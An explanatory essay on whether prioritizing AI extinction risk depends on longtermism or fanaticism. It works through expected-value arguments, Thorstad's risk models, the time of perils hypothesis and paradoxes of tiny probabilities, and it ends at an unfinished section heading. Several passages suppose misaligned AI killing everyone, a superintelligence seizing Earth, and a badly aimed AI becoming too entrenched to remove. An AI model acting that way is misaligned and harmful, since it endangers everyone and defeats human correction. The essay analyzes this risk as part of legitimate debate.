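# Does Prioritizing AI Extinction Risk Require Longtermism or Fanaticism?

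## What do priority, longtermism and fanaticism mean in this dispute?

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether preventing human extinction from artificial intelligence should be a priority, and supporters disagree about why. Some appeal to the enormous number of people who could live in the future if humanity survives. Others count only the people alive today, all of whom would die. Since 2022, much of the debate has been about whether the argument from people alive today is enough to justify the priority on its own.

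Several prominent critics dismiss the worry about extinction along with longtermism, the theory about distant generations that they think lies behind it. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for a paper critical of language models, responded in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the letter's hypothetical risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of AI systems already in use. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach had made a similar complaint at greater length in the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022). They argued that money spent preparing for future pandemics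 cannot also treat today's chronic illnesses, and they saw a permanent tension between certain gains for the living and speculative gains for generations that may never come. They also worried that an investor in a dangerous technology might happily fund research on distant catastrophes if it kept regulators away from present ones.

Alexander (2022) had already replied to this line of thought in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, which addressed effective altruists, a movement of people who look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. He took his dates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He concluded that, for anyone under about 50, AI with the wrong goals might "kill you and everyone you know". People can care about that risk without having a view about the far future.

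Alexander's point was mostly about presentation. He left open whether longtermism is true, and thought philosophers who are moved by it should say so. With everyone else he preferred to talk about existential risk, because people see the problem immediately and can't accuse the speaker of neglecting those who suffer now. Their objections are then about the question that most needs settling, whether there is a high chance that everyone dies soon. He also made a stronger claim, which is much easier to doubt, that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" rarely recommend different things in practice.

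The reply also works only against critics whose complaint is longtermism. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, identified five main complaints among the hostile reactions: the risks are speculative, the warnings draw attention from present harms, companies use them to escape regulation, they would deprive society of AI's benefits, and they feed hype. A critic can hold all five without any view about distant generations. The writer Cory Doctorow, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), does not believe that current techniques will lead to intelligence, and calls the worry a distraction at best. If Doctorow is right about the technology, the argument based on the risk to people alive today fails, and the argument based on the size of the future holds only as a bet on a very small chance.

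### The terms

Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die within a stated period. Existential risk is the probability of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Most later writers adapt the definition in Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013). The difference between extinction risk and existential risk matters here because someone who cares only about people alive today has an obvious reason to fear extinction, but a weaker reason to fear a loss of potential that leaves everyone alive. Published estimates often don't separate the two. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey of machine learning researchers that combined extinction and "permanent and severe disempowerment" in a single figure.

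Expected value is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example of Alexander's, a donor can either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain or buy a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the first option is worth 100 million deaths averted (1 billion × 1/10), and so is the second (10 billion × 1%). Someone who counts only the living should be indifferent, while someone who also counts the generations that the war would prevent should strongly prefer the second. Alexander admitted that he had to rig the figures to make these two people disagree, and he doubted that real donors ever face such a choice.

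Whose lives to include in the sum is a question for moral philosophy. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, which in this dispute usually means people now alive. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explained in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) that on this view extinction is terrible for those it kills but does no harm to people who never come into being. He contrasted this with the total view, which judges outcomes by their total wellbeing, so additional happy lives are a gain.

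Longtermism comes in a weaker and a stronger form, and critics don't always say which one they are attacking. The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, defined longtermism as the view that people today should treat protecting future generations as *a* key moral priority, one among several. Strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) presents the academic version, that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our choices, and defends it specifically for decisions about which career to choose and how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is open to them. MacAskill said he preferred to promote the weaker claim because he was more confident of it. The fear that people alive today will lose out for the sake of future generations applies mainly to the strong version.

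Fanaticism is the view that a chance of a good, however small, is better than a certain good if the uncertain good is large enough. A fanatic about money would give up a guaranteed month's wages for a lottery ticket at any odds, provided the jackpot was big enough.

### What "priority" can mean

In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of two companies building AI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Such a broad group could agree partly because calling something a "priority" commits nobody to very much. People use the word to make at least three claims.

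One claim is that governments should spend much more on AI extinction risk than they do. This is modest in one respect, because AI need not be the top priority or even near the top. The extra spending only has to be worth more than it costs. Shulman and Thornley try to show this for the United States government with standard cost-benefit analysis (comparing a policy's costs with the money value of its benefits).

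A second claim is that a donor's next dollar does the most good in AI safety. For this to be true, AI safety has to beat every other use of the dollar, including malaria nets. One claim can easily be true without the other. A town's fire brigade may deserve a larger budget even though nobody would call it the best charity in the world. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, found the idea of such a ranking "a little bit fake". He wrote about AI risk now and then, which was nearly all he could do about it as a columnist, and gave a tenth of his subscription revenue to global health. Nobody he had read was $75 million short of funding a plan with a high chance of averting extinction. That is a fair point about one person's time and attention, where returns fall off quickly, but it is less convincing about a foundation, which has to send its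 next grant somewhere.

The third claim is that society should slow the development of AI even if this requires real sacrifice. The pause letter of March 2023 called for such a slowdown. Unlike a budget increase or a donation, slowing down forgoes whatever good the delayed systems would have done, some of it for people now living. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum 2015) lists giving up a technology altogether among the sacrifices that perhaps only far-future benefits can justify. A six-month pause is much milder than giving up AI. Still, the claims need separate answers, because an argument that counts only present people could succeed for spending and fail for slowing down, or succeed for both and fail for the donor's next dollar.

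### Future people, small chances and near dates

People in this debate tend to confuse three questions: whether future people count, whether the probability of catastrophe is small, and whether the harm is near in time. The phrase "long-term AI risk" makes these easier to confuse. In an example of how a risk manager might sort the dangers, Sætra and Danaher describe an AI system that destroys humanity as a "long-term and low probability risk", as though the two went together. Many people who fear extinction from AI would deny that the risk is either distant or improbable.

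People may prioritize a near-term risk mainly because of its effects on the distant future. Alexander observed that the typical biosecurity project with longtermist funding aims to stop pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. Its funders may still care most about what happens after that. Beckstead, Singer and Wage wrote that the deaths of billions would be very bad, but that the worst thing about human extinction, by far, would be the absence of future generations. That reasoning applies even if extinction is imminent. So a longtermist and a person who counts only the living can both worry about AI in the 2030s and still disagree a great deal about how much to spend on reducing the danger.

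Baum cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years from now at 25% a year. At that rate, a life saved in 20 years counts for about one eighty-seventh of a life saved today. To people who feel this way, a danger "within decades" already seems remote, so Alexander's pitch may move them less than he hoped. Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, reports a similar pattern in conversations. People first deny that advanced AI would kill anyone, but it turns out that they mainly don't expect it in their lifetimes.

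As for small probabilities, Yglesias gives an example of the reasoning that puts people off longtermism. Suppose climate change has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction, and killing half of humanity would cut that to 0.0001%. If the future is big enough, a certain kind of longtermist logic recommends the killing. But the people he calls AI worriers were claiming a large chance of disaster within 20 to 40 years, and he thought that claim contentious as a matter of fact and not at all as philosophy. (A large risk can still leave any one donor with only a tiny chance of making the difference, which is a separate worry.)

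The astronomical-value argument is that extinction would destroy humanity's entire future as well as the present generation. Greaves and Tarsney write in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that this future could last millions or billions of years if things go well. If the lives in it would be good, and their absence would be a loss, that loss would be far greater than the deaths of everyone now alive, so even a slight reduction in extinction risk would have immense expected value.

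The present-people case counts only people alive today, so it needs no premise about the unborn. AI might kill all of them, and people already pay, privately and through their governments, to reduce much smaller dangers of death. If spending on AI safety reduces this danger at a comparable price, they should pay for that too. The case depends heavily on two factual questions, the size of the risk and its tractability, meaning how far extra money or work reduces it.

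### How the present-people case developed

The approach is older than the worry about AI. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American appeals judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, a particle-accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism. According to the magazine Reason, he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. Baum reports that Posner thought some measures against extinction were justified even if only the present generation and the next one matter. Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he judged, 22 years ago, that they would need decades of scientific advance.

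In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) agreed that each of the risks Posner discussed deserved more effort. But he found the general framework thin and unevenly applied, and thought the conclusions depended on arguments specific to each risk. Posner had shown that one could do calculations about the end of the world without mentioning distant generations, but not that they would give the same result for a new risk.

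Baum accepted what he called the far future argument but noted that many people don't. He went through the known catastrophic threats and asked which actions against them only that argument could motivate. Almost all of the threats could strike in the near future, and many of the precautions bring unrelated benefits such as better public health. He concluded that most actions, covering most of the total threat, can be motivated without appealing to the far future, though a few expensive ones can't.

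The 2022 forum debate brought AI to the center. In his answer to Alexander, MacAskill conceded that a sane world would do far better on global catastrophic risks even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he worried about what people recruited on that basis might do later. They might decide that the danger was small compared with what a well-behaved AI could do for them personally, up to "a digital immortality of bliss", and advocate building it faster. Or they might drift away to other things if AI progress slowed. He preferred to promote the goal itself, which would still apply if the facts changed.

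That summer Eli Lifland tested the claim that concern for people alive today is enough to justify prioritizing existential risk, and concluded that prioritizing it does require caring about future people. Yglesias was unpersuaded. He argued that if someone studying bed nets discovered a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes, the task would be to convince people that the parasite was real, and their broader worldview would hardly matter. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Yglesias was asking whether a probable extinction is worth great effort to prevent, while Lifland was asking whether preventing it should come first when other causes compete for the same effort.

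The argument has since moved into economics, government and popular writing. Shulman and Thornley, who name Posner and Baum as precedents, say that the case for preventing catastrophe does not depend on longtermism, and Leigh told the audience in Tasmania that standard valuation methods support large spending even with no weight on the unborn. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) put the stakes in terms of the living. They write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In their online supplement *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to a warning shouted, without complete certainty, at a friend about to drink poison. They also speak there of "our real loved ones" dying with very high probability, so they are not arguing from a small chance.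 In another supplement, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they care about how the future of the universe goes as well as about the children alive today.

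## Which premises does the argument from the size of the future need?

The astronomical-value case began as an argument about lost time. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that the supercluster has ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If people could instead exist as simulations on computers powered by the stars, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ lives a century.

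Bostrom concluded from these numbers that utilitarians who want to maximize total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", even though the numbers may seem to be a reason to rush. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least that long.

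Later versions of the argument rely much less on astronomy. Bostrom (2013) supposed that a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) gave humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, with ten billion people in each century, and still got 100 trillion expected future people, over 10,000 for each person alive today. In their academic paper, Greaves and MacAskill also allow for space settlement and digital minds, and according to Thornley's *Summary* they put any reasonable estimate at 10²⁴ or more.

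The argument has six premises:

1. The expected number of future people is vast.
2. Their lives will be good on average.
3. An outcome is better if it contains more good lives.
4. A life counts equally whenever it takes place.
5. People today can lower extinction risk, and the effect lasts.
6. People should do whatever maximizes expected value.

If all six premises hold, even a small reduction in extinction risk does more good than almost anything else. The case for prioritizing AI also requires that AI is a large part of the risk and that money or work can reduce it. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, £1 billion of grants lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that ruins the future by 0.001 percentage points. With 100 trillion people at stake, the grants save a billion lives in expectation, or 10,000 lives for every £10,000. The best global health charities save about four lives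 for the same money.

The 0.001 is only a supposition, but in this example AI safety comes out ahead by a factor of 2,500, so doubting a premise changes the result only if it reduces that advantage by more than 2,500 times. The two options are equally good if the expected number of future people is about 40 billion. The comparison is also only about where the next grant should go. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard arguments establish just a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is true.

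### Future people, bad lives and discounting

Without premise 3, the future drops out of the sum. What remains on a person-affecting view is the harm to the living, which Bostrom put at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life. That is a disaster on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important without dominating everything else. (He made an exception in case people now alive survive long enough to enjoy the settled universe themselves, which gives them a reason to want technology sooner.)

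Greaves and colleagues reply that people with person-affecting views should still be strong longtermists. Advanced AI could shape the world for a very long time, so giving it the right values could prevent a great many bad lives. But this is no longer an argument about preventing extinction. It also won't persuade anyone who counts only people now alive, because the bad lives would belong to others. It does apply to people with an asymmetric view, who think creating a miserable person is bad but failing to create a happy one is not. They have a reason to work on AI, but their aim would be to avoid a cruel future, and some of them might prefer extinction to a serious risk of one.

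Premise 2 determines whether the argument favors survival at all. Bostrom called it a weak assumption, since people commonly think that today's lives are worth living, and a civilization able to settle galaxies could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. Moderate doubt about the premise changes little. If the future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to be good, and a factor of five is small next to 2,500. If the odds are reversed, the expected value is negative, and the size of the population means the argument strongly favors letting extinction happen. In Bostrom's figures, simulated people outnumber biological ones by about 10¹⁵ to one, so the average quality of life depends almost entirely on how well simulated people would live, which nobody knows much about.

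To support premise 4, Greaves and colleagues ask whether one should save one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years. It seems clear that one should save the two. Greaves and colleagues accept that a pound today is better than a pound in ten years, but only because people expect to be richer later and will then get less out of an extra pound. That reason doesn't apply to torture, since pain doesn't become milder by happening later.

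Someone who rejects this and discounts wellbeing itself needs only a small rate to block the conclusion. At 1% a year, a life lived 1,000 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. A permanent population of ten billion is then worth just a hundred years of itself, or ten billion lives, and the AI example needs 40 billion. The break-even rate is about 0.25% a year. Bostrom said that his conclusion could survive some discounting, which is true at 0.1%, but the advantage over global health falls from 2,500 to 2.5. (A population that grew enormously in the next few centuries would change these figures.)

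Many philosophers find it hard to justify discounting for time alone. A more respectable reason to discount is that nobody may be around to enjoy the future. Matthew Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, describes discounting for this reason as the standard approach in economics. An extinction risk of 20% in every century works like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year, which is already close to break-even. The philosopher David Thorstad, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, bases his main objection on this effect of extinction risk.

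### Thorstad's models

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants most of the premises for the sake of argument. More good lives are better, their dates don't matter, and people should maximize expected value. What he questions is how much future a cut in risk really buys. He starts with a model from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence is worth *v*, every century carries the same extinction risk *r*, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

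v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% that comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth. At 0.1% it comes to nearly 1,000.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. So the gain is

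fr × v/r = fv.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens survivors' expected future in the same proportion. At r = 20% and f = 1%, the chance of survival rises by 0.2 percentage points, survivors can expect five centuries, and the gain is 0.01v. At r = 2% and the same f, the chance rises by 0.02 points, survivors can expect 50 centuries, and the gain is again 0.01v. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

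That defeats the claim that tiny reductions have astronomical value, but it does much less damage to the claim that governments should spend more. Ten billion people living through a century is a trillion years of life, so 0.01v is ten billion years. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) uses $100 as a rough price for a year of life from the best global health charities. At that price, a 1% cut in this century's risk would be worth $1 trillion, and whether to fund it would depend on its cost.

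Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions one at a time. Measuring the cut in percentage points weakens the case further for people who think the risk is high, because a cut of a tenth of a point gains 0.005v when risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. Assuming that later centuries are worth more helps a little. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth from now is worth 10v, then removing 1% of this century's risk gains 0.05v at 20% risk. If it grows quadratically, so that the tenth is worth 100v, the gain is 0.45v. At the same 20% risk, but without growth, an action that cut risk by a tenth in every century forever would gain only five-ninths of v.

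The result changes completely if the danger passes. The time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level *s*. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

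The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, and it is always less than v. The rest is the improved chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. If the danger lasts only for this century, the whole expression shrinks to frv/s. With r at 20%, f at 1% and s at 0.01%, that is 0.002 × 10,000v, or 20v, which is 2,000 times the gain in the original model. The formula gives these gains for other cases, still with 1% of a 20% risk removed:

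| Dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.2v | 2v | 20v |
| 2 centuries | 0.16v | 1.6v | 16v |
| 5 centuries | 0.09v | 0.8v | 8.2v |
| 10 centuries | 0.04v | 0.3v | 2.7v |
| 50 centuries | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.01v |

These agree with the paper's own table, which uses a 10% cut and so has figures ten times as large. (One sentence in the draft pairs a gain of 160v with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%. By Thorstad's formula the gain there is 16v, and 160v belongs to 0.01%.)

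So the large gains require a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 0.01% a century. For the total later risk to be that low, human-caused risk, which Ord thinks is nearly all of today's risk, has to fall to almost nothing and stay there. If it does, high risk today is once again a reason to act, because frv/s grows with r.

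A sudden jump in the value of a century could have a similar effect. A commenter on Thorstad's forum version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), pointed out that humanity uses so little of the Sun's energy that later centuries could be worth a billion times as much as this one. Suppose that happened after five centuries. At 20% risk a century, humanity has a one-in-three chance of getting there, and removing 1% of this century's risk would gain about 3 million v even if the risk in later centuries never fell. Thorstad answered that he had tested steadier kinds of growth but hadn't considered a sharp rise that then levels off, and he encouraged the commenter to work it out. The argument therefore needs the time of perils unless we can assume a very fast expansion.

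### Will the danger end?

In a comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman expects extinction risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He thinks wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilization would stop biological attacks. Countries outside a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter. Local production would let economies regrow, and space colonies would survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI, meaning AI with the goals its makers intended, would block threats from misaligned AI and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman's timeline of a few centuries would put the gain nearer 8v than 20v.

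Thorstad examines three arguments of this kind and finds none of them strong enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope is short on detail, and he tries to supply some by asking what a more united world would do. By his reckoning a world government would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as a large nation does, and so at most 20 times the reason to care. To get from 20% to 0.01%, risk has to fall 2,000-fold. (A stronger motive might produce a more than proportional result, but nobody has shown that it would.)

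Thorstad rates Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument, which adapts a standard model of economic growth, among the best. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move labor and research into safety. Under some conditions, risk then falls fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad objects that risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them toward it. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

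Settling space would help protect humanity from asteroids, but natural risks are a small part of the total. Ord puts natural existential risk this century at one in 10,000 and total existential risk at one in six. A superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth would be very unlikely to leave a colony on Mars alone. Colonies light-years apart might have years of warning, but we are millennia from building them, so a dangerous period that lasted until then would be long.

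Thorstad leaves aligned AI to a footnote, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. For AI risk, however, it is the most important reason to expect the dangerous period to be short. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone could probably also protect everyone if its goals were good. It could spot engineered diseases early and prevent anyone from building a hostile rival. The dangerous period might then last only decades, and in many scenarios humanity would survive it by getting the AI's goals right, which would also keep humanity safe afterwards.

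This story has gaps. Humanity might survive because AI progress stalled or because governments kept the systems weak, and either way humanity would have no protector. A system able to police the world for billions of years would also be very hard to remove if its makers had chosen its goals badly. In that case extinction risk would be low, but premise 2 would be in doubt.

A participant in the discussion of Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025) asked why the many people who work on AI risk and are very pessimistic about alignment don't give up and donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, if they are longtermists. Based on the model, a possible answer is that if AI is both the main danger and the cure, a high chance of failure does not by itself reduce the value of trying, and if only one century is dangerous, it increases that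 value. They would have a good reason to quit if their work removed hardly any of the risk, so that f was close to zero.

The time of perils hypothesis can matter even to someone who doubts it. Someone who gives it a 10% chance, and otherwise accepts the constant-risk model, should expect a gain of about 2v. At a 0.1% chance, the gain is only 0.03v. Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued over which probability is closer to right. One asked readers to imagine waking from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century, and doubted that they would expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st. Another pointed out that the sleeper would already know that humanity had survived. Risk might also oscillate, wander at random or keep climbing, and several of those patterns make lasting danger more likely than a brief peak. The first commenter conceded that such general considerations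 might lower the odds to somewhere between 10% and 0.1%, but not to one in 100,000. That range seems about right as a starting point, but facts about AI could change the odds a lot.

Vasco Grilo attacks premise 5 more directly in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*. Preventing extinction in a given year makes nearly worthless futures less likely, but it need not make astronomically good ones much more likely. In the extreme case, it only delays the last human's death from 2049 to 2050. Grilo expects the effect to shrink exponentially for more valuable futures, and most of his result depends on that assumption. Still, he is right that worlds saved by a narrow margin may have worse prospects than the average surviving world. This point weakens the case for measures that only postpone a danger more than it weakens the case for a lasting solution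 to alignment, if one exists.

### Background risk and birth rates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad makes three objections to how longtermists calculate the value of reducing existential risk. One concerns Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplies 10¹⁶ lives by one in 100 million. This treats a billion years of survival as a single gamble, when humanity would have to get through ten million centuries in a row. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of doing so, it would need an average risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put today's risk at 15% to 20%, so the required reduction is much larger than it sounds, and later generations would have to achieve most of it. Someone who accepts the time of perils hypothesis can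 answer that risk will be tiny in those later centuries anyway, so the objection depends on whether that hypothesis is true.

Longtermists also tend to ignore other things that might kill everyone. Thorstad's example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of preventing biological catastrophes. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%, and assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Their most favorable method gave a cost of between $0.125 and $5 for each year of life saved. If the total extinction risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduces risk only in this century, the cost rises further, to between $250 and $1,000, which is above the $100 benchmark.

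This correction lowers the value of reducing AI risk less than the value of reducing biological risk. In the constant-risk model, removing 1% of one danger gains 0.01v times that danger's share of total extinction risk. The biological risks in this example make up between a fortieth and a tenth of the total, so the gain shrinks by a factor of 10 to 40. If AI makes up half of the total, as some may think, the gain from removing 1% of AI risk shrinks only by a factor of two.

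The remaining objection is that low birth rates may keep the number of future people small. Longtermists often ask how many people a planet or galaxy could support, but people in rich countries no longer have enough children to fill the space they have. Worldwide, women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. That is below the 40 billion that the AI example requires.

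Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Mathers, doubted that low fertility can last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad had already answered that fertility is falling quickly even in those groups, and that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. Greenblatt also pointed out that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no group clearly opposes it. This point is harder to dismiss, and Thorstad accepts that digital populations could be far more likely than human ones to fill the room available.

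If most of the future's value lies in the lives of digital minds, however, an AI that killed everyone might go on to create that value itself. Grilo thinks humanity would very likely leave suitable successors if AI wiped it out. The astronomical-value case against AI extinction therefore needs the premise that the AI's own future would contain far less value than humanity's. The case against asteroids doesn't need this premise. Many people who fear misaligned AI believe it, but defending it requires an argument about what such an AI would want and whether it could feel anything.

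The economist Philip Trammell argued in the same discussion that Greaves and MacAskill had refuted Thorstad in advance with their asteroid example. He reasoned that if giving to asteroid monitoring does more good in the long term than the best health charity does in the short term, then longtermism holds for decisions about where to donate. Others replied that most longtermists don't donate to asteroid monitoring, and that a defense based on well-understood orbits doesn't apply to AI. The asteroid figures also depend heavily on the size of the future. In Thornley's *Summary*, spending $1.2 billion lowers extinction risk by one in 300 billion. At that rate, matching the best health charities requires roughly 10¹⁷ expected future people, over a million times as many as in the AI example.

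Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeros". In a podcast interview quoted under Mathers's post, he said that critics usually answer each of his objections separately. They say there might be a one-in-10⁸ chance that he is wrong about population, so their argument can lose eight zeros and still succeed, and then they say it can lose nine more over the time of perils. Losing both reduces 10²⁴ expected people to ten million, and the AI example then fails by a wide margin. But those odds are much lower than the evidence on either question justifies, and 10²⁴ is already an average that includes short and empty futures, so removing all 17 zeros counts some of the pessimism twice. A longtermist can also start from Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimate that a settled Milky Way could hold 10³⁶ lives, which would leave 10¹⁹ after the same losses. Nearly all of the expected value would then come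 from outcomes with a minute probability, and the case would depend on accepting premise 6 even for probabilities that small.

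## Does the argument from the size of the future require fanaticism?

The sixth premise of the astronomical-value case is that people should do whatever maximizes expected value, even when the probabilities are minute. Many philosophers find this fanatical. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite good v, there is a finite good V so large that a gamble with probability ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than having v for certain.

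Anyone who maximizes expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to accept this. The gamble has an expected value of εV, so it is better than v whenever V is greater than v/ε. If ε is one in a trillion and v is one life, the gamble is better whenever V is more than a trillion lives. On a total view, each additional good life adds as much value as the one before, so there is always a large enough V.

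Bostrom illustrated the problem in a short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to reward him. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he sees a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the promise is honest. If he maximizes expected value, he should hand over the wallet once the mugger offers more than a quadrillion happy days. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, so a donor who maximizes expected value should fund it even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

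A fanatic can still refuse a particular mugger. Fanaticism means that for any given odds, some prize would be big enough to make up for them. But a real mugger has to name a prize, and Pascal may find a promise of ten times as many days more than ten times harder to believe. Similarly, a fanatic who cares about the long-term future still has to ask whether humanity's future could be big enough to make up for the actual odds.

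### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a series of choices that each seem sensible can end in fanaticism. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that chance, then 1,000 years at 99.9% of the new chance, and so on. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

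| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 2,302 | 10²³⁰² | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 10,000 trades, the person's chance of surviving the night is about one in 22,000. Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first.

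One response is to accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and insist that the last ticket is the best. Another is to be timid and refuse one of the trades, which means holding that at some point no prize, however large, would make up for losing a thousandth of the remaining chance. The only other option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Making each loss smaller doesn't help, because the devil can offer more trades.

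Someone who gives up transitivity could give something up to swap the last ticket for the first, and the devil could then start again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside and compare the other two. The most natural reason to be timid is that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point more happy years add almost nothing. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is already very close to the limit, and you must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings ten billion happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. Someone who accepts this limit may have to choose the first gamble to avoid the extra second of misery.

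A limit doesn't get rid of long shots either. In another of their examples, historians in Utopia are almost sure that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and even a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. So helping a few people if the conspiracy theory is true could be better than helping everyone alive if it is false.

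### Wilkinson's defense and its price

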